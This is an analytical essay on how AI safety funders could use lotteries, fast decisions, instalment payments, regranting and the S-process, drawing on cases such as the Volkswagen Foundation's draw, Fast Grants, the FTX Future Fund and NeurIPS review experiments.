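Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the foundation's first draw. Staff cut 594 applications to a shortlist of 119, from which a jury chose 17 winners and rejected 34 proposals. The 17 winners then went into a lottery drum with the remaining 68 proposals, and the foundation drew 17 projects. The jury had already chosen five of these, so there were 29 awards in total. Because the jury's winners were included in the draw, the drawn projects were a fair sample of everything the jury considered fundable.

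Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that patent applications were similar too. The foundation concluded that the draw had not reduced quality, but this evidence is too weak to show that. With perhaps 60 projects in each group, the true difference could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Publication is also a poor measure of whether a project produced a breakthrough, which was the purpose of the programme.

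Women submitted one in six of the approved proposals before the lottery and one in four afterwards. Short, anonymous applications can't explain this, because the programme had used them since 2013. The foundation attributes the rise to the draw letting in more early-career researchers, more of whom are women, whereas juries tended to choose established ones. However, *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) lists only 67 awards before the change and 117 after it. The number of women therefore rose from about 11 to about 29, and with counts this small, the change in their share could easily be luck.

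Accounts differ on how much work the draw saved. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, which summarises a talk by the programme's director, Ulrike Bischler, says the draw spared jurors from choosing between proposals they couldn't tell apart. But Röbbecke and Simon found that the procedure became considerably more complex, because the jury also had to decide which of the proposals it hadn't chosen were good enough to enter the draw. Staff still had to cut several hundred applications to a shortlist, which Bischler described as time-consuming.

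The Volkswagen Foundation closed the programme after its 2021 round. The closing notice, *Experiment!*, describes the programme as exceptionally well received and gives no reason for ending it. The closure was probably part of a wider reorganisation. After an outside evaluation in 2020, the foundation decided to cut its large number of programmes. Its new strategy still mentioned the lottery as a good example of experimenting with selection, and it has since tried distributed review, in which applicants judge one another's proposals. Some researchers had criticised the lottery as arbitrary, but there is no sign that their criticism ended it.

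### Would a lottery suit alignment grants?

A lottery would suit small grants better than large ones. Suppose two proposals look equally good, and another 40 hours of investigation would raise the chance of picking the better one from 50% to 60%. If the better project is worth more than the other by a fifth of the grant, the investigation adds value equal to 2% of the grant on average. At $100 an hour it costs $4,000, so it pays for itself only on grants above $200,000. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion that lotteries suit smaller grants better doesn't depend on them. A lottery is reasonable for grants like those of the Long-Term Future Fund, which averaged a little over $40,000. For a $20 million laboratory grant, almost any further investigation that might change the decision is worth the time.

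A few projects may also matter far more than the rest. For a proposal in the true top 1%, a lottery among the top 30% would cut the chance of an award from about 85% to about a third. A funder that believes such projects exist should therefore fund the strongest proposals directly and use a lottery only for those near the funding cutoff.

Fang and Casadevall would reply that nobody can identify the most important projects in advance, so it is better to spread the money widely. This argument is somewhat persuasive in alignment, where experts disagree about entire research directions. But a lottery helps an unpopular direction only if its proposals enter the pool, and proposals that divide reviewers often miss a cutoff based on average scores. A funder could adopt a looser version of New Zealand's rule and admit any proposal that one or two reviewers firmly support.

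The biggest problem with a lottery is that it could fund harmful proposals. An unlucky draw in most fields wastes some money, but in alignment it could fund work that makes AI systems more capable without making them safer. An average score can hide this risk. If two reviewers give a plan 6 out of 6 and a third gives it 3 because of what others might do with the results, it averages 5 and enters the pool. A funder would need to check for harm separately before the draw and remove dangerous proposals however well they scored. That check takes expert time, and the quick screening that saves reviewers time in a lottery is unlikely to replace it.

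Applicants could also try to improve their odds by splitting one project into five applications. Fang and Casadevall's limit of one application per person would help, though a team could still apply under several members' names.

A lottery suits open calls better than grantmaking in which an investigator develops each grant. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often judge proposals one at a time and reshape them along the way, so there may be no group of finished proposals near the funding cutoff to draw from. UK AISI's Alignment Project did have such a group when it chose 101 of more than 800 short forms. It could have advanced the 80 clearest choices and drawn the other 21 from the next 40. Its reviewers would then not have had to rank forms they could barely tell apart after a week's reading. They would still have had to read every form, so this kind of lottery would do little to reduce the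 workload of a funder with ten times as many applicants. Holding the lottery before review would limit the workload, but the funder would never consider most of the ideas.

### Measuring what a grant achieves

Funders usually can't tell what their grants achieve by comparing funded applicants with rejected ones, because the rejected applicants were weaker to begin with. A lottery solves this problem if chance alone decides who wins, since any later difference between winners and losers that is larger than luck would produce is then an effect of the grant.

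Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's lottery in this way. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and had 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The sample was too small to rule out that winning cut a researcher's output by a third or raised it by almost two fifths. The study also compared winners with losers, so it can't show whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel does. To test that, a funder needs two groups like the Volkswagen Foundation's.

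An alignment funder would have the same problem with sample size. Suppose 60% of funded teams produce work that independent experts consider useful, and 45% of the teams that lost the draw also do. A study would need about 170 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A call that drew 20 winners from 40 borderline proposals would have to run eight or nine times to reach that number. Several funders could reach it sooner by agreeing on what to measure and pooling their results.

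Many applicants who lose the draw would find money elsewhere, especially if the number of donors grows. Comparing winners with losers would then show what the grant added, which would help the funder decide where to give next, but it would understate the value of the research. The funder would have to follow the losers as carefully as the winners, so it should ask all applicants before the draw for permission to contact them later.

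## What is lost when a funder decides in days?

A funder that decides in days probably loses little if it only cuts the time proposals spend waiting to be read. Cutting the hours evaluators spend on each proposal is riskier, and a funder with ten times the money and the same staff would be tempted to cut both. No fast programme has compared its choices with those of a slower one, so any estimate of the loss is a guess. Experiments with shorter proposals suggest the loss may be small. Delay also does harm, and for urgent work that harm can outweigh the gain from a better decision.

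### Fast Grants

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, Stripe's chief executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu took ten days to set up Fast Grants, a programme for COVID-19 research. The application form took half an hour or less to complete, and a panel of 20 biomedical researchers made the decisions (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). The founders promised an answer within 48 hours and later relaxed this to two weeks. The programme gave over $50 million to more than 260 projects, in grants of $10,000 to $500,000 (Stiffman, 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*).

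About 4,000 applications arrived in the first week. Even with only one reader per application, each panel member would have had 200 to read, which would have taken about 17 hours at five minutes each. The panel probably relied heavily on track record. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest grant, told Borthwick that the programme "found people who had a history being highly productive" and invested in them. Selecting people by track record is quick, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

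The 48-hour promise did not always hold. A Toronto paediatrician applied on 6 April, got approval on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. That was still far faster than the usual wait of many months.

Some of the grants produced useful results. One went to SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale that many laboratories adopted. Mills's grant supported the TOGETHER trial, which had tested 11 treatments by early 2022 and reported that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. But the US Food and Drug Administration declined to authorise fluvoxamine for COVID-19 in May 2022, and two American trials, COVID-OUT and ACTIV-6, then found no clear benefit. TOGETHER also showed that ivermectin did not keep people out of hospital, which was worth knowing quickly because many patients were taking it.

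The founders later surveyed recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Recipients have reasons to be generous to a funder that might support them again, and they had to guess what they would have done without the money. The founders did not ask the applicants they had turned down whether their work went ahead anyway. The 64% is probably far too high if most of those near the funding line did go ahead, but believable if hardly any did.

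Even if the 64% figure is accurate, it shows only that the money mattered, not that the panel chose well or that another month wouldn't have improved its choices. Drawing names at random from a list of competent virologists might have produced much the same answers. Stiffman quotes Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, as saying that many efforts to improve science have had good ideas and intentions "but without good evidence".

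### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including through AI safety. It opened a call for applications on 28 February 2022 and closed it three weeks later. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 1,700 applications and 69 awards, an acceptance rate of 4%. The awards totalled $26 million or $27 million (the update gives both figures). Staff decided on a large majority of applications within about two weeks.

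Few applications won funding unless the first reviewer scored them at least 6 out of 10. About 340 reached that score, and the fund supported 18% of them, or roughly 61. That leaves only about eight awards for the other 1,360 or so. The first reviewers may have been good judges, or later reviewers may have deferred to them.

The Future Fund moved quickly without skipping checks. According to *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022), two people reviewed every application, and at least two more experts read most of those that were funded. Before a typical grant went out, one person recommended it, a staff member screened it for legal and other risks, another endorsed it, and someone gave an independent final sign-off. Coefficient Giving now requires fewer sign-offs than this.

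An open call can give applicants quick decisions and still take evaluators a lot of time. This one took staff about twice as long as they had hoped, largely because they kept debating borderline cases. Around 12% of applications missed the two-week target, mostly because they were complex, expensive, late or in unfamiliar fields. Staff estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour, and they shelved plans for another call.

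The fund's regranting programme was even faster. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked these regrantors' recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. In one case the fund approved a grant within 24 hours for a law student to do biosecurity work, because the student had to answer a law firm's job offer and would have been lost if the fund had investigated for a month.

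Beckstead and colleagues thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of these grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors. This shows the regrantors shared the staff's taste. It provides little evidence about whether the grants worked, because most were only weeks or months old.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers. The collapse ended the Future Fund, but it is not evidence against quick grant decisions. The fraud was on the donor's side, so uncovering it required investigating the donor, not spending six months on each applicant. Speed did affect who was hurt, because grantees who had already received money could start work, though some then faced demands to return it. Others had made plans around payments that never came. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent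 events*, Stern invited some of the affected grantees to apply for replacement funding.

The field also lost some evidence in the collapse. The regranting trial was due to run until October, when staff planned to review the quality of its grants systematically, but the fund closed before publishing a review.

### Quick grants for alignment

OpenAI borrowed the name for *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme launched with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in December 2023. It offered laboratories, nonprofits and individuals $100,000 to $2 million each, and graduate students $150,000 for a year. OpenAI wanted people new to alignment to apply and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Jan Leike, who co-led the team behind the programme, reported in 2024 that it had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications.

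OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email each quarter and for public results at the end. But it broke up the superalignment team in May 2024, within months of the awards. The people who had chosen the projects were no longer together when the first results came in, which made it harder to learn from the choices or renew the best grants. No public assessment of the 50 projects has followed. OpenAI's newer scheme is slower. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* gives an application deadline of 3 May 2026 and a notification date for successful candidates of 25 July, 12 weeks later.

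Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking in 2026 by shortening both its investigations and its approvals. It removed the most steps for grants it considered clearly above its bar. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A Fields Medal is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence that someone can run an institute or pick useful alignment problems. There are no results to judge yet. Fast-tracking the strongest grants is risky because the funder has to decide which ones qualify before investigating them. In the reliability model, even a proposal that scores at the 99th percentile on one review has only an even chance of being in the true top tenth.

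BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, offers small grants of up to $20,000 through an application form that takes 15 minutes. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* lists an average decision time of five days and a total of 1,362 grants by late November 2026. A mid-2026 tally counted about one full-time person working on BlueDot's grantmaking. If that is still roughly right, each grant got little more than an hour of attention, and less after subtracting the time spent on rejected applications. An hour may be plenty for grants this small.

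BlueDot has not published outcomes. BlueDot's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* said the programme had worked and called some of the grants high-impact, but gave no measure of either. At that point, the programme had made only 77 grants, worth just over $50,000.

The website grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in July 2026 with three reviewers and grants of $5,000 to $50,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a plan to decide in weeks instead of months, and the organisers aimed to finish by 28 July. According to payment records at Manifund, the platform that handled the money, they had paid 18 grants by about 5 August, 11 of them after the target date, and had offered eight more. Some of the late payments may have followed decisions made on time. Several grants rested on a single reviewer's recommendation. The reviewers could also see one another's scores,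 so when two agreed, the second opinion may not have been independent.

| Programme | Typical or promised time | Awards | Average award | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours, later two weeks | over 260 | about $190,000 | under 7% |
| Future Fund open call | two weeks | 69 | about $385,000 | 4% |
| Future Fund regranting | 72 hours | 168 | about $185,000 | – |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | four weeks after the deadline | 50 | about $200,000 | 2% |
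| BlueDot Rapid Grants | five days | 1,362 | about $3,200 | – |
| grantmaking.ai, first round | about two weeks after the priority deadline | 26, including offers | about $31,000 | – |

For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, which was not a rapid programme, had a median response time of 29 days, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

The best-documented benefit of fast grants in alignment is a head start. In late 2023 four regrantors at Manifund gave $143,200 to researchers to test whether studying sudden changes during a model's training could help explain its inner structure. The team became Timaeus, a research organisation that later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thinks Timaeus would probably have found the later money anyway, and puts the gain at several months. Richardson worked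 for Manifund and chose this grant as an example of success, but the claim is modest and the team's founder agrees with it.

### Who hears in time

The Future Fund hoped its call would attract company founders from outside its usual circle, but most of the promising applications came from people already in its areas of interest or in the effective altruism community, a movement that many AI safety donors belong to. One reader said three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to hear of a call, think of a project and write it up. Another, who was looking for such funding, heard about the call only in April, after the deadline.

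*Not so fast with fast funding* (2022) accepts that Fast Grants worked in the pandemic, but argues that making such programmes the norm would seriously harm transparency and equity. BlueDot's call is always open, which avoids the problem of short deadlines. But BlueDot tells applicants that they are more likely to win if they have taken its courses or are active in the field. It is easier to decide in five days when the applicant is familiar, so fast funders will tend to drift toward people they know.

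Rejected applicants also lose feedback. The Future Fund gave almost none of them any, and Beckstead argued that doing so would have taken too much staff time. A commenter replied that a team able to judge thousands of proposals well in two weeks should be able to give a sentence on each. Ticking a reason from a list would take seconds and might reduce the number of hopeless applications in the next round.

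### Deciding with less to read

*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a short application form that the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation tried in 2012 and 2013. Applicants wrote at most 1,200 words, a committee marked each proposal as reject, revise or interview, and everyone had an answer within eight weeks of the deadline. The centre received 228 eligible proposals over four rounds. Applicants still spent an average of seven days on each proposal, despite the short form. Unlike the Future Fund, the centre gave rejected applicants written comments, and resubmissions made up a third of the 2013 rounds. The study shows that the process is workable, but not that it selects good proposals, since nobody scored longer versions of the same proposals for comparison.

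A second Australian study, *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (2015) by Herbert, Graves and colleagues, did compare simplified reviews with official ones. It used 72 proposals to the National Health and Medical Research Council. The official panels had 12 members and read about 100 pages per proposal. In one simplified version, panels of seven met to judge the nine-page research plan and the applicants' track record. In the other, two reviewers read only the research plan. The simplified decisions matched the official ones for 72% to 74% of proposals, just under the 75% the researchers had set as acceptable.

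The saving is large, but the loss may be greater than 72% to 74% agreement suggests, because two procedures often agree by chance when most proposals fail. If each funded a fifth of the proposals at random, they would agree on 68%. However, a second official panel would also have disagreed with the first on some proposals, so the short version does not account for all of the 26% to 28% disagreement.

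The Dutch Research Council went further in an early-career competition for awards of €800,000. It gave a random half of panel members the full proposals and the applicants' CVs, and gave the rest the CVs with a one-paragraph summary of each project. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) found no detectable difference in how the two halves ranked the applicants.

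An expert may be able to learn most of what matters from a paragraph, or panel members may judge the CV and use the proposal to confirm that judgment. The trial can't show which explanation is right, and the second would be worrying, since judging applicants mainly by their records seems to widen gender gaps and disadvantage newcomers. Li and Agha's finding that NIH panels learned something beyond applicants' track records is another reason for caution. The Dutch researchers also compared rankings, not later results, so the full text might have improved a few choices without noticeably changing the averages.

 

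The result may not carry over to alignment, where many applicants are new and have short CVs. A CV also doesn't show whether a project would speed up AI capabilities, and a one-paragraph summary may leave out the detail needed to judge that.

Funders can also save time by removing the panel, as the US energy research agency ARPA-E does. Its programme directors still read outside experts' written reviews, but they skip the meeting and the search for consensus. The directors' record is mild evidence that a well-informed individual can do without a committee. The US National Science Foundation removes the outside reviewers as well in two small programmes, one for urgent work and one for untested ideas. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH* reports that these programmes usually pay out in under a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for typical federal science grants.

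### How long is a better decision worth waiting for?

Suppose a good project is worth 3% less for every month it starts late, and a bad one is worth nothing. A quick decision picks a good project half the time. A longer investigation raises that to 60%. The two are equally valuable when

0.60 × 0.97^t = 0.50

where t is the delay in months. Taking logarithms gives t = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.60) ÷ ln(0.97), or 6.0 months. If the investigation takes less than six months, it is worth the wait. If it takes longer, the funder should have decided at once.

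The break-even delay, in months, for other assumptions:

| Value lost per month | Chance of a good choice rises from 50% to 55% | To 60% | To 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 18 | 33 |
| 3% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

How long a wait is justified depends on the ratio of the two chances, not the difference. Going from 10% to 20% also adds ten points, but it doubles the expected value and would justify waiting almost two years at 3% a month. A funder looking for rare successes should therefore be more patient than one choosing among solid projects, if investigating helps it find them.

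How fast alignment research loses value depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. If a project is useful only until a date three years away, and its value is proportional to the time left, it loses about 2.8% of its value in the first month of delay. If the date is ten years away, it loses 0.8%. The 60% investigation then breaks even at a delay of 6 months in the first case and 20 months in the second. Coefficient Giving gives the possibility that transformative AI is only a few years off as a reason for its faster decisions. This fits the calculation, since delay matters more on a shorter timeline, but even with three years left, a month of careful investigation would still be worthwhile by these figures.

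The result depends more on the value of a wrong pick than on the timeline. If a wrong pick is still worth half as much as a good one, the break-even delay drops from six months to about two, because there is less to gain from choosing well. If a wrong pick does harm equal to half a good project's value, the break-even delay rises to 15 months. If the harm is as large as the benefit would have been, the quick decision is worth nothing on average and is never the better choice, however long the slower decision takes.

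The example also treats one grant in isolation. Suppose a grantmaker has nine other proposals waiting, each of which will get a quick decision. Spending another month on the first proposal gains 0.08 of a good project, after allowing for the delay to that proposal, but loses 0.135 across the other nine. An extra week would still be worthwhile. So an investigation that is worth six months when no other proposals are waiting may not be worth one month when others are, and tenfold funding growth with the same staff would make the queue much longer.

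Often, though, a decision that takes three months contains only a week of work. If a project loses 3% of its value for each month of delay, doing that work immediately would save about 8% of the value with no loss of quality. This is the strongest argument for Coefficient's shorter approval chain, but it supports the shorter investigations less well.

### Paying in instalments

A funder that decides quickly can also leave itself a chance to change its mind. If it has $100 million for projects that cost $1 million each, and half of its quick picks are good, paying everything up front funds 100 projects, 50 of them good.

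Suppose each project gets $200,000 first and the other $800,000 only if it passes a check some months later. If the check is right 80% of the time for both good and bad projects, half of the projects pass and the average cost is $600,000. The funder can then start 167 projects and fully fund 67 good ones, compared with the 60 it would have found through the longer investigation, and it avoids the initial wait.

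If the check is right only 60% of the time, the funder completes 50 good projects, no more than before. Early results in alignment are hard to interpret, so the check could be this inaccurate. The funder also has to make about 330 decisions instead of 100, which is a problem if it is short of evaluators. Instalments therefore suit projects with a clear early test, such as whether an experiment reproduces a known result on a small model, and suit theory much less.

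BlueDot does this on a tiny scale in its technical project course. Participants can get $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once they have promising results, applying again each time. Its grants of up to $20,000 come as a single payment, with a report due within 60 days of the end. By then BlueDot can only respond to problems by refusing the next grant, but with an average award of $3,200, closer supervision would probably cost more than it saved. BlueDot takes more care over larger sums, and its *Grants* lists about four weeks for decisions on seed funding of $20,000 to $200,000.

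Milestones work best when they test the research itself. A team can hire four people and publish a website on schedule while its central idea fails. ARPA-E's directors review progress regularly, change milestones as they learn more and stop some projects early. Directors need to understand the work and have time to follow it, so this approach moves effort from before the grant to after it.

Short grants also create problems for researchers. Few people will leave a secure job for three months' pay, and a laboratory can't recruit well if it might lose half its budget in a few months. Quick renewals help. If the funder promises to decide two months before the money runs out, based on the project's results instead of a new proposal, a successful team never has to stop work.

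Renewal by a different funder is less of a safeguard than it looks, because the first funder's decision can influence the second's. Timaeus's founder believes that Manifund's public support helped Timaeus win later funding. If a second funder mistakes the first one's quick approval for the result of a careful investigation, one hurried judgement decides both grants.

### What later checks can't undo

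Once a team has published a technique that makes AI systems more capable but no safer, withholding its second instalment can't undo the publication, so a funder has to catch such projects before the first payment. The Future Fund screened regrants for this kind of harm and blocked few, though staff thought their caution might also have stopped some worthwhile projects. Brooks also lists funding harmful projects among the risks of grantmaking.ai, but considers this risk manageable.

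A funder can screen most small grants for harm quickly. An evaluator needs only minutes to see that computing credits for replicating a published safety result are unlikely to hurt anyone. Screening is harder for the few proposals where harm is plausible and judging the risk requires specialist knowledge. A funder can promise decisions within five days for ordinary cases and let any reviewer suspend that deadline for the harder ones, much as the Future Fund took longer over its hardest 12%.

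Paying in instalments limits how much a dishonest applicant can take, but it doesn't recover money already paid. Checking identities and references before paying is more useful, and neither takes long. Paying only against receipts, as BlueDot does for its smallest grants, prevents some fraud, but it would exclude anyone who can't afford to pay first, so it is a poor way to fund a year's salary.

Damage to a funder's reputation spreads beyond the grant that caused it. In May 2022 a commenter on Beckstead's post asked whether putting the FTX name so prominently on the Future Fund was a mistake, since any scandal at the exchange could hurt effective altruism as a whole. Nobody from the fund answered. Six months later the exchange failed, and organisations that had done nothing wrong had to explain where their money came from.

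## Can the supply of evaluators keep up?

Hiring alone probably can't keep up with tenfold growth. Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks, including AI, grew roughly twofold or slightly more between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take seven to ten years. Funders can add evaluators faster by giving budgets to trusted individuals, recruiting part-time recommenders or having applicants review one another. Of these, only applicant review adds evaluators automatically as applications increase. People in the field disagree about whether grantmakers are scarce.

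### The dispute over a shortage

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field was missing good grants because it had too few people to make them. Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, and that without the hire this money would usually sit in an account for another year. Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker who estimated that 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide, had already made a similar case, having regularly seen promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them properly.

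The shortage of evaluators depends partly on how grantmakers choose to spend their time. Coefficient has shifted towards active grantmaking, in which staff help create projects. Muehlhauser says this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals or renewing grants. Coefficient closed a call for proposals to free staff for this work, so some applicants lost a place to apply.

Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He could name five established organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use. SFF moves millions of dollars to groups like these after temporary evaluators have looked into them for a month or two. Alexander asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and why SFF should continue if it doesn't.

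Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want to rely less on Coefficient. It may have worthwhile uses for more money that fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may have funded it recently and be unable to reassess it every few months, or may not have reached it in the queue. More grantmakers would help only with the last two problems. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year. The examples are therefore weak evidence that Coefficient overlooks obvious grants.

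A third commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of these reasons applied to each applicant. This would take little time, and it would help SFF distinguish an organisation that Coefficient had doubts about from one it hadn't got round to.

A middle answer to Alexander's question is also possible, since a short review may be enough for an organisation with a long record but not for one that doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that his own grant programme made 42 awards from 654 applications, and that some good ideas missed out because the programme couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

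Marcus Abramovitch questioned the numbers, estimating that about 1,400 people work full time on AI safety and 50 work as grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would cover only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could do useful work if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if there is more money than good projects, some grantmakers should perhaps work on projects themselves.

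Coefficient's public figures give a similar ratio. It made about 226 AI safety grants in 2025 and has about 70 staff in the area, which is about three grants per person, or six or seven if only half of the staff investigate grants. The ratio understates the workload because it leaves out rejected proposals, advice to grantees and the search for founders. It also doesn't measure whether this extra work is worthwhile.

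Coefficient doesn't seem to lack applicants. It extended its application deadline in May because too few people had applied, but more than 1,500 did, according to an email that a rejected candidate later posted. Muehlhauser says generalists can start straight out of university, but that Coefficient has too few experienced managers to take on many of them. It also leaves jobs unfilled when nobody meets its standard. If an unfilled job really delays $30 million of good grants by a year, that standard may be too high, unless a weaker grantmaker would do serious damage.

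Buhl, another commenter, asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring. In the previous section's example, a longer investigation raised the chance of a good pick from 50% to 60%, and each month of delay reduced a project's value by 3%. After a year's wait, the careful decision is worth 0.60 × 0.97¹² = 0.42 of a good project, compared with 0.50 for deciding at once. This suggests that funding on less evidence would be better than leaving the money unspent for a year.

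If a bad grant does half as much harm as a good one does good, the late decision becomes the better one, worth 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the quick decision. Hazell's impression is that AI safety funders have already become less demanding about investigations than they were a year earlier.

Aaron Scher pointed out to Muehlhauser that more people to judge applications won't help much if funders have plenty of money but few strong applicants. The case for hiring then depends on whether active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser reports strong success with it but gives no figures, and Scher had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it. Buhl, who has done some incubator work, suspects that founding one organisation yourself usually achieves more than persuading other people to found a couple.

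The evidence for a shortage of evaluators is strongest where proposals and renewals are already waiting. It is weaker for active grantmaking. Muehlhauser expects new hires on his team to spend most of their time on active grantmaking and strategy work.

### What happened when a conference grew

The growth of the machine learning conference NeurIPS is close to a natural experiment. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. They repeated the test in 2021.

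| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that would change in a rerun | about half | about half |

Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on about 35% of all submissions. The real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

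Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, while disagreement fell by three points. That fall could easily be chance, since a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of ten points to a rise of four. Growth could have made decisions slightly less consistent, but not much less.

Unlike most funders, NeurIPS gains potential reviewers as submissions grow, because many of its authors can also review. The experiments show that reviewing need not get worse when submissions grow fivefold if the pool of reviewers grows too, but not that a fixed staff could handle five times as many proposals. The conference also changed its procedures between 2014 and 2021, so improvements in one part of the process may have hidden a decline in another.

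Nor do the experiments show that the committees chose the right papers. Among the papers accepted in 2014, review scores hardly predicted later citations.

NeurIPS submissions grew most after the second experiment, reaching 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a two-committee result for either year, so it is unclear whether the same level of agreement has lasted. At ICLR, the estimated correlation between reviewers' opinions fell as submissions grew about eightfold. Funders that expect to recruit reviewers as fast as applicants arrive could see a similar decline.

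### Regranting

Regranting, which gives chosen individuals their own grant budgets, is probably the quickest way to add evaluators, because regrantors can keep their jobs and start with people and projects they already know.

Regranting needs few staff. Manifund, which uses regrantors among other methods, made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025 with roughly one full-time person. That is about eight staff hours per grant, not counting the regrantors' own time.

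The drawback of regranting is that each grant usually depends on one person's opinion. A good regrantor may know more about an applicant than a panel could learn from a form, but the funder has no second opinion to check the regrantor's against. The decisions may therefore be no more reliable than a single reviewer's.

Regranting also makes it easier for a harmful project to get funded. Suppose each of ten regrantors has a one-in-ten chance of failing to notice that a project would do harm. If they judge independently and the applicant approaches all ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. A central check for harm, like the one the Future Fund used, is therefore worth keeping even when the funder delegates everything else.

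Choosing regrantors is also hard. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, proposed letting many people start with very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who do well. This would train new grantmakers and test them on real decisions, but a few grants are a poor test of skill. If one person picks successful projects 60% of the time and another 50%, and each makes ten grants, the better picker will have more successes only about 59% of the time. The weaker one will come out ahead about 25% of the time, and they will tie the rest of the time. A funder would need many more grants, or a good way to judge the reasoning behind them, before it could rely on a regrantor's record.

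### How the S-process combines opinions

SFF distributes money through the S-process. Part-time evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. Software turns these estimates into a simulated set of grants.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to allocate. They rate the value of the first, second and third $100,000 given to each project:

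| Project | Ana's ratings | Ben's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 8, 1 | 9, 7, 1 |
| Y | 6, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 4 |

These ratings are their value curves. Ana and Ben take turns giving $100,000 to the project where it would do the most good by their own ratings:

1. Ana gives to X, which she rates at 10.
2. Ben also gives to X. Its second $100,000 is worth 7 to him, compared with 6 for the first $100,000 to Z.
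3. Both now rate more money for X at only 1, so Ana gives her remaining $200,000 to Y, and Ben gives his to Z.

Each project receives $200,000, and Ana and Ben share the cost of X. If they had averaged their ratings and required at least 5, only X would have been funded. The S-process can therefore fund projects that evaluators disagree about, which matters in a field where experts disagree about whole research directions. Wang's study of rejected papers is a reason for caution, because choosing papers with one keen supporter worked no better than a lottery. But SFF picks its recommenders individually, and they can look into an applicant before backing it.

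Recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them between simulations. Funders also have value curves, which determine how much they defer to each recommender. In at least one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let funders adjust the final amounts.

Value curves are easy to get wrong. If Ana had entered 6, 0, 0 for Y, her last $100,000 would have gone to X, where she thought it would do little good. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the recommenders, describes a similar case from SFF's 2026 round. An experienced colleague's curves initially gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. After the critic objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants.

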